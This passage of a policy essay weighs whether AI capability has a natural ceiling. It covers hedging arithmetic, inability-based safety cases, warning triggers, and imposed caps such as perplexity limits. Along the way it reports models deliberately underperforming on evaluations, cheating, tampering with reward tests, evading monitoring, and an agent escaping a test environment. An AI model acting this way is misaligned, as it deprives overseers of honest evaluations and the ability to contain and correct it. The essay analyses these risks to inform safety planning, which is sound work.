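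A ceiling near human level would remove this problem for all of these techniques, so a mistake about the ceiling would undermine all of them at once. Dung and Mai call their ratings exploratory and base them on argument, not experiments. But their advice follows from the arithmetic: researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

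### Can anyone estimate the probability?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI catastrophes. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules and the cards. There are no similar past events or precise models for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear whether a policy would help or harm. People also value outcomes differently. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

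Nobody can measure p the way an insurer measures the risk of a crash, but planners do not always need to know it. If informed people put p anywhere between 20% and 95%, the hedge that costs 1 is worthwhile at every estimate in that range. Their disagreement matters for the hedge that costs 10, because its threshold of 67% falls inside the range.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish "speculative" risks, which further research might show to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. By contrast, a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events nobody can foresee, so more research would not change it much. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as speculative. The height of the ceiling is uncertain in the same way, since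 research could in principle show whether it lies below the danger level.

The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction because estimates of the risk of nuclear war also depend on judgement. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

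Its more important objection is that people may treat an uncertain danger as no danger. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were rare and the extrapolation relied on too many unproven assumptions. By the time there was enough evidence to settle the question, the virus had spread around the world.

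This is a fair warning, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose doing nothing. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal of policy, which is roughly what the astronomers did. With a 2% chance that the ceiling is missing, the hedge in the example saves only 0.6 on average and is not worthwhile. Finding out first whether the ceiling exists, and hedging only if it doesn't, would be worth up to 0.02 × (30 − 1), or 0.58. The astronomers had time to wait for better measurements because any impact was seven years away, but governments facing the coronavirus did not, because cases multiplied while they waited. For planning, whether a risk is speculative therefore matters less than whether people will learn the answer in time to act on it.

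### Policies for either future

Some precautions do harm if the ceiling turns out to be low. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating power and putting AI under central control, perhaps by licensing only a few companies to build advanced systems. But they worry more about people using AI to dominate or exploit others, and the defence against that is to spread power, often by making AI widely available. They doubt that a compromise between the two defences would work.

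The conflict changes the calculation. If tight control removes 30 of the loss when the ceiling is missing but does 10 of harm when it is there, then it pays only if p is below 75%, even if it costs nothing to run. A policy that helps in both cases pays whatever p is, provided it is cheap enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

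- **Protecting society in general**, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building capacity**, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules and international cooperation.
- **Preparing for particular harms**, with early warning systems, defences against known risks, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
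- **Spreading AI and authority over it**, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

They regard the policies in the first three groups as "no regret" because these help whatever happens. Spreading AI would help if the technology stays under ordinary human control but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They still recommend spreading it cautiously, while getting better at changing course.

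Those two recommendations can conflict, because nobody can recall an openly released model once people have downloaded it. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about money, arguing that a government would find it easier to tighten sanctions quickly with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor counter, with good reason, that when many products depend on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. The conflict may also be smaller than they suggest. The AI Futures Project says most proposals to regulate AI for safety have tried to protect open-source projects, and it expects companies' own systems to become dangerous long before open ones do.

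OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) draws a similar contrast between two schools of thought. The first expects AI to spread like earlier technologies, giving society time to adapt, so conventional policy should work. If this school is right, OpenAI wants almost no new regulation of models about as capable as those of November 2025. The second expects superintelligence to arrive too fast for society to adapt in the usual way, so AI companies would have to work closely with several governments on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI calls a "resilience ecosystem" essential in both cases and compares it to cybersecurity, which developed to protect the internet.

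OpenAI has a commercial interest in light regulation, and it offers no test for when to switch from one approach to the other. Its expectations were a poor guide to timing. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, but its models proved the local smoothing conjecture that year.

People who disagree sharply about the ceiling agree on much of what to do. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three forecasters who expect superintelligence. The five agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or other critical systems. They also want independent audits, and governments that watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree about whether control could be enough without alignment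 once AI systems become much more capable than people.

The essay also states that Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that their view had failed if, within a decade, somebody developed and deployed AI systems that could do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. That is a fair test, but it would come too late to serve as a warning in a safety plan, because the systems would already be in use. Both sides want measurements that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

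### Doubt as a reason to wait

The philosopher David Thorstad draws more relaxed conclusions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His main reasons are that good ideas become harder to find and that growth usually runs into bottlenecks. These are reasons to expect a stall in AI progress rather than a ceiling on the returns to intelligence, but some of his conclusions would follow from either.

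Thorstad thinks that without a singularity, windfall clauses, which would require AI companies to share extreme profits, are less urgent, though still worth having. Thorstad also thinks that people who warn of existential catastrophe then have more to prove. They must show how one AI system could dominate the world when rivals and governments have time to respond. They must also show how a less powerful system could do enough damage, given that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is distant, they must explain why people should act now, when current safety research may not suit future AI and later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

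A low ceiling would support Thorstad's points about domination and damage, but it would not be a reason to postpone action, because AI could reach a low ceiling next year. The case for postponing depends on slow progress, and the evidence for slow progress has weakened since he wrote. He observed that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. METR reports that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take three years, though a system that handles tasks a thousand times as long is not necessarily a thousand times as intelligent.

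Bottlenecks have not stopped the recent acceleration either. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because extra AI labour roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power preventing it. He adds that such a shortage could still slow progress later. Thorstad may therefore be right that there will be no singularity, but his case for leaving the problem to later generations looks much weaker than it did in 2024.

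The AI Futures Project would act now even if a danger were 50 years away. It compares AI to antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage, which would be easier to deal with today if people had started working on them decades ago.

### Safety cases that rest on inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains. In industries such as nuclear power, regulators must approve a safety case before granting a licence. The simplest safety case for an AI system is that it is too weak to do serious harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) found that AI developers were relying mainly on such inability arguments.

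*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how the argument works. Testers list the ways a system, or someone using it, could cause a disaster. For each one, they design a proxy task that the system would have to be able to do first. To show that a system could not take over a power grid, for example, they might ask it to break into a small test network. They then train the system specifically for that task. If it still fails, they conclude that it could not cause the disaster.

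The conclusion depends on several further assumptions. The training must bring out whatever ability the system has, and the testers must be about as good at thinking of attacks as the system and its users. The system must also remain unable to do the proxy tasks for as long as people use it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.

A system could also fail a test on purpose. When METR assessed GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review caught the model cheating many times. METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

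Inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous, stop working as models improve. A safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol could have cited its failure to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra broke in, so the same test would not support a safety case for it.

A ceiling below the danger level would provide an inability argument that covers every future model. Proxy tasks could not establish such a ceiling, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The evidence would have to be either a known reason for the limit, as with the random door code that no amount of intelligence can guess, or a long period in which better models did not get better results.

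Developers sometimes reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, which relied on a staff survey that was too small and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not consider whether AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

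*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that an explicit argument makes it easier to see how a change in one piece of evidence affects overall safety. A developer that relies on a ceiling should therefore list it as an assumption, name the safeguards that depend on it, and say what result would show the assumption is wrong.

### A plan that changes with the evidence

Such a plan relies on the ceiling conditionally. Planners use the safeguards that need it for as long as the measurements support it, and prepare replacements in case they stop doing so:

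| What the plan assumes | Result that would count against it | Response to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can resist persuasion by AI | AI outperforms skilled human persuaders when people have something real to lose | Base approvals on physical evidence, with no conversation with the system |
| Alert defenders can stop AI attackers | A model breaks into a test network that well-equipped defenders are protecting | Disconnect the most dangerous equipment |
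| Overseers can foresee the effects of an action about as well as the AI can | AI forecasters beat human teams for several seasons in a row | Allow only actions that people can reverse |
| Slower developers can catch up | The leader's advantage grows for a year | Give defenders early access to the leader's systems |

Waiting for such a result costs less than hedging at once, but only if the warning comes in time. In the original example with p at 90%, hedging now brings an average gain of 3 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 2. A planner who waits bears that cost only if the ceiling turns out not to exist, so the average net gain is 0.1 × 29, or 2.9, if the warning always comes in time. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a timely warning is above 69%, or above 97% if p is 50%. People who doubt the ceiling should adopt low-cost hedges now and wait only on the costly ones.

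How early a warning must come depends on how long the response takes. If capability doubles every D months and the response takes T months, the alarm has to sound when capability is at 1/2^(T/D) of the danger level:

| Time needed to respond | Alarm level if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Alarm level if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% of the danger level | 75% |
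| 6 months | 31% | 56% |
| 12 months | 10% | 31% |
| 24 months | 1% | 10% |

Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. If time horizons start at 27 hours and double every 3.6 months, they would reach that level in about 19 months. A government that needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment would finish about five months too late if it started now. To finish in time, it would have had to start when time horizons were about 10 hours.

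Capability measurements may not be precise enough to show when a safety plan's trigger has been reached. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to 13 months of progress at the recent pace. A trigger needs a margin for this kind of error as well as for the time it takes to respond.

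Anthropic has already had this difficulty with one of its own thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

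METR's estimates of the acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Lorica, so no one can say with confidence on which day the factor passed 2. It would be safer to act once a factor of 2 was plausible than to wait until it was certain. That would cause more false alarms, but a plan can tolerate many of them if each response causes little loss. If responding to a real alarm prevents 30 times the loss that the response causes, acting is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 30 is real.

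The choice of measurement can matter even more than its precision. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate, with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so an alarm based on benchmarks could go off a year and a half before one based on everyday work. The gap would be longer if AI improves more slowly at everyday work than on benchmarks, as Naam finds at OpenAI.

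Benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is in an ordinary job, as Naam argues, but they may be the better guide to danger because an attacker can choose the tasks that AI does best. A sensible plan could use benchmark results to trigger easy steps, such as more frequent tests, and results from everyday work to trigger more demanding ones.

It must also remain possible to carry out the response. Dung and Mai recommend keeping other alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, and people and equipment need to be kept in reserve too. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its billing clerks cannot switch off its AI agent as soon as a test shows it is unsafe.

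Evidence could also justify relying on the ceiling more. Suppose planners start with p at 50%, and a year without progress on the relevant tests has a 90% chance of happening if there is a protective ceiling and a 10% chance if there isn't. One such year raises p to 90%, and a second raises it to nearly 99%, beyond the point where the original hedge is no longer worthwhile. This assumes the two years are independent evidence, which they may not be, since a chip shortage that held back progress in one year could easily last into the next. Defenders would also have to keep beating the best systems in tests throughout, because progress could stop at a level that is already dangerous.

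## Could people impose a ceiling if nature does not supply one?

If planners lose confidence in a natural ceiling, they could try to impose a capability cap, which is a limit on how capable AI systems may become. If every developer kept its systems below the danger level, containment, a balance among AI systems, and institutional checks would all be more likely to work, as they would under a low natural ceiling.

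A cap on intelligence is only one of the limits people have proposed, and each of the others leaves a different gap:

| What people limit | Example | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | No model may score above a set level | Any number of copies at that level |
| Computing power for training | No training run above a set size | Better methods that get more from the same computers |
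| Copies and speed | No operator may run more than a set number of calculations per second | One very capable system |
| Autonomy | A person must start and approve each task | An owner who removes the restriction |
| Pace | Capability may double at most once a year | Any level, eventually |

Computing power is the easiest of these to police, because training needs large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can count. But limiting computing power does not cap capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that some training methods add more capability than others per unit of computing, and its main example is training models to reason at length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes a related point about laws that assume progress comes from bigger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to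 predict huge amounts of text. Companies can also improve results by letting a finished model run for longer on a question.

A limit on the pace of progress can be useful even though it doesn't stop progress. In the earlier example, time horizons reached the danger level in about 19 months, but the government needed two years to prepare. At half the pace, time horizons would take just over three years to reach that level, and the government would be ready a year before then.

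### From closed gates to rising limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep people from building smarter-than-human general AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls for closing the "gates" to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would still allow systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a program that is excellent at predicting protein shapes but does nothing else. To enforce this, he suggests capping training at about 10²⁷ calculations and operation at about 10²⁰ calculations per second. The operating cap, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would limit the number and speed of a model's copies as well as its size.

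MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Someone running 16 hidden H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach the training limit.

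Aguirre's looser training limit would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most of them took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even the stricter limit would become less effective if methods kept improving. If the computing needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations would need less than 10²⁴ in just over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. It concedes that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

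By October 2026 people inside the industry were also discussing caps. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an annual Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofits, thought people may need to limit how intelligent future systems become. The speakers gave few details, and the conference's rules prevented Newton from naming them. He lists some alternatives to a cap, including limits on computing power, on the number of copies a system may run and on the use of the best models for AI research. He also notes that nobody has the means to enforce such limits. A single company or country could not impose them, and the US government opposes them.

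On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a cap on superintelligence that would change over time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats building smarter AI as imperative, but the first of its two principles is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold (both quoted in Downes, 2026).

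A limit defined relative to people resembles the assisted-human level. It could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

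Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh as a criticism of the principle, because a building code that lets a builder add a floor after each successful inspection still limits the builder, provided the inspector can refuse. The criticism is fair when a proposal gives no one the power to inspect and refuse.

### Measuring intelligence by prediction

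A cap on intelligence requires a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which their chief scientist, Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text.

To calculate perplexity, testers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 if the model was certain, 0.69 if it gave the right token 50%, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error:

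perplexity = e^(average error)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 31.25%. Its errors are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.16, which average 0.69. Its perplexity is therefore 2, which means that on average it is as uncertain as someone guessing a fair coin toss.

OpenAI measured its models on a collection of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The errors below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

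| Model or range | Average error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because perplexity measures what the training achieved. If a company finds a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power, a limit on computing power would miss the improvement, but the model's perplexity would still show it. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also stayed informative while many benchmarks have become too easy.

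But perplexity cannot fall forever, because part of any text is unpredictable. No one can reliably predict whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum" if she chooses between them at random. If a text consisted entirely of coin tosses, the lowest possible average error would be 0.69, and a superintelligence would do no better than a model that had learned only that the coin was fair. If half the tokens were coin tosses and the rest were fully predictable, that minimum would be 0.35, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.41.

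Nobody knows the floor for real text, so a given step is hard to interpret. Suppose the error falls from 0.76 to 0.69. That step removes 44% of the removable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 15% if the floor is 0.30. The floor also limits only how well models can predict text, so they could keep becoming more dangerous after reaching it.

Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If two models make the same total error of 760 on a passage, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76 and the one that divides it into 800 scores 0.95. Testers could avoid this by dividing the total error by the number of characters rather than tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,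 think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies.

Deciding where to set the cap is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of the measure. Anyone who set a cap at 0.70 today would be guessing whether the danger level was above or below it.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

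Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback, to teach it to solve scientific problems and write code. This later training can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining error than o3, so a cap on that error would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it scored only 137 to o3's 149.

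OpenAI's history shows the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's error in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. It would restrict more now, because pretraining began improving rapidly again with GPT-5.3.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily inflate a model's measured error without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a crude example: a model that assigns zero probability to the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears, but could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be enough to comply with a cap. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻³⁰, that token's error would be 69, and the average would rise by about 0.07.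 A model with a true error of 0.69 would then appear to have an error of 0.76.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model further to see what it can really do. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cases. They are less sure about changes made in good faith, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which may make it unclear what its perplexity means.

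The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. A model that gets a reward whenever its program passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would catch much of what perplexity misses, but perplexity has two advantages over them. A model can deliberately underperform on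 a capability test, but has much less opportunity to do so while it is still learning to predict text. Developers can also watch perplexity during pretraining and stop before they have finished building a system above the limit. Stopping when either kind of measure reaches its limit would be safer than relying on one.

Larsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think even a simple perplexity cap would be worthwhile, since it would slow progress and give governments a standard they could improve. But they find it plausible that reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even more capable systems under the same cap.

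### How an imposed ceiling differs from a natural one

A natural ceiling applies to everyone, including criminals and governments that have signed no agreement. It needs no inspectors, and nobody gains by trying to exceed it. But whoever breaks an imposed cap gains an advantage, which grows as more of the others comply. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". One company can accept that disadvantage for a while, but it has little reason to do so indefinitely if its rivals continue.

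Even a small risk of violation accumulates across developers and years. If ten developers each had an independent 3% chance of breaking a cap in any year, the chance that all ten would respect it for ten years would be about 5%.

A broken cap could also leave people worse off than no cap. A natural ceiling limits attackers and defenders equally, but a violator can exceed a cap while law-abiding defenders stay below it. Without the cap, the defenders might have developed systems as good as the violator's. In the earlier example with ten contests in a row, a 400-point advantage gave the AI system a 39% chance of success on a single try, compared with 0.1% when the sides were equal.

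The cap's success therefore depends on whether inspectors can find a violator before its system passes the danger level. Suppose the cap is at a quarter of the danger level and capability doubles every 3.6 months. A violator starting at the cap would reach the danger level after two doublings, so inspectors would have about seven months to find it.

That margin could vanish because of what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Companies barred from building better models can still discover better ways to build them. If research continued at its usual pace for a year under the cap, the unused improvements would be worth about three doublings, or a tenfold gain. A company that broke the cap could use them all at once and go straight past the danger level, and so could anyone who stole them. A natural ceiling creates no such overhang, because no amount of research would raise achievement beyond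 it.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. People might use that time to improve security and alignment, and might lift the cap gradually or never. Larsen and colleagues would still prefer to restrict the research as well, as the MIRI draft does. But restricting research is far more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would have to judge which ideas researchers may pursue, and a new training method can fit on one page.

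An imposed ceiling has some advantages over a natural one. A natural ceiling may be far above the danger level, whereas people can try to set theirs below it, leave room for error and raise it when their defences improve. They can also limit the number of copies, which a natural ceiling on intelligence would not do. But this requires a good estimate of the danger level, and companies will press for a high ceiling because a low one would delay valuable products, possibly including medical treatments. If the ceiling is too high, every developer could obey it and still build a system that nobody can contain.

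### Limiting intelligence or limiting access

Luuk thinks it would be better to limit what AI systems can access and know than to cap their intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* distinguishes three routes to a fast catastrophe. In the first, the means of disaster already exist behind a narrow barrier, such as a password-protected control panel that can release a dam's water. An agent with the password needs hardly any intelligence, so a cap would not help. In the second, an agent gains power through purely digital steps. In the third, it has to invent new physical technology. A cap would add little protection there, at least against a fast catastrophe, because the necessary experiments already slow the agent down.

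This is a good argument against relying on a cap alone, but limits on access work only if the system cannot get around them. Luuk counts breaking into a computer as a gain in control, not in intelligence, but a more intelligent agent is more likely to find a way in. A cap would make limits on access more reliable by keeping the system's ability to break in below what the barriers can withstand. Altman and Brockman, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), give a broader version of this reply. They argue that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

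A cap that developers apply before or during training also avoids Luuk's earlier objection about reducing a running system's intelligence in time. It may be easier to supervise than limits on access, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, while millions of customers decide what access to give those models. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper.

A cap would therefore help most on the digital route, where Luuk's bottlenecks are weakest. But a cap based on a general measure such as perplexity could not limit hacking ability alone. Lorica notes that falling prediction error has brought advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity together. A cap strict enough to keep AI systems from breaking into well-defended networks might also hold back their work in mathematics and medicine.
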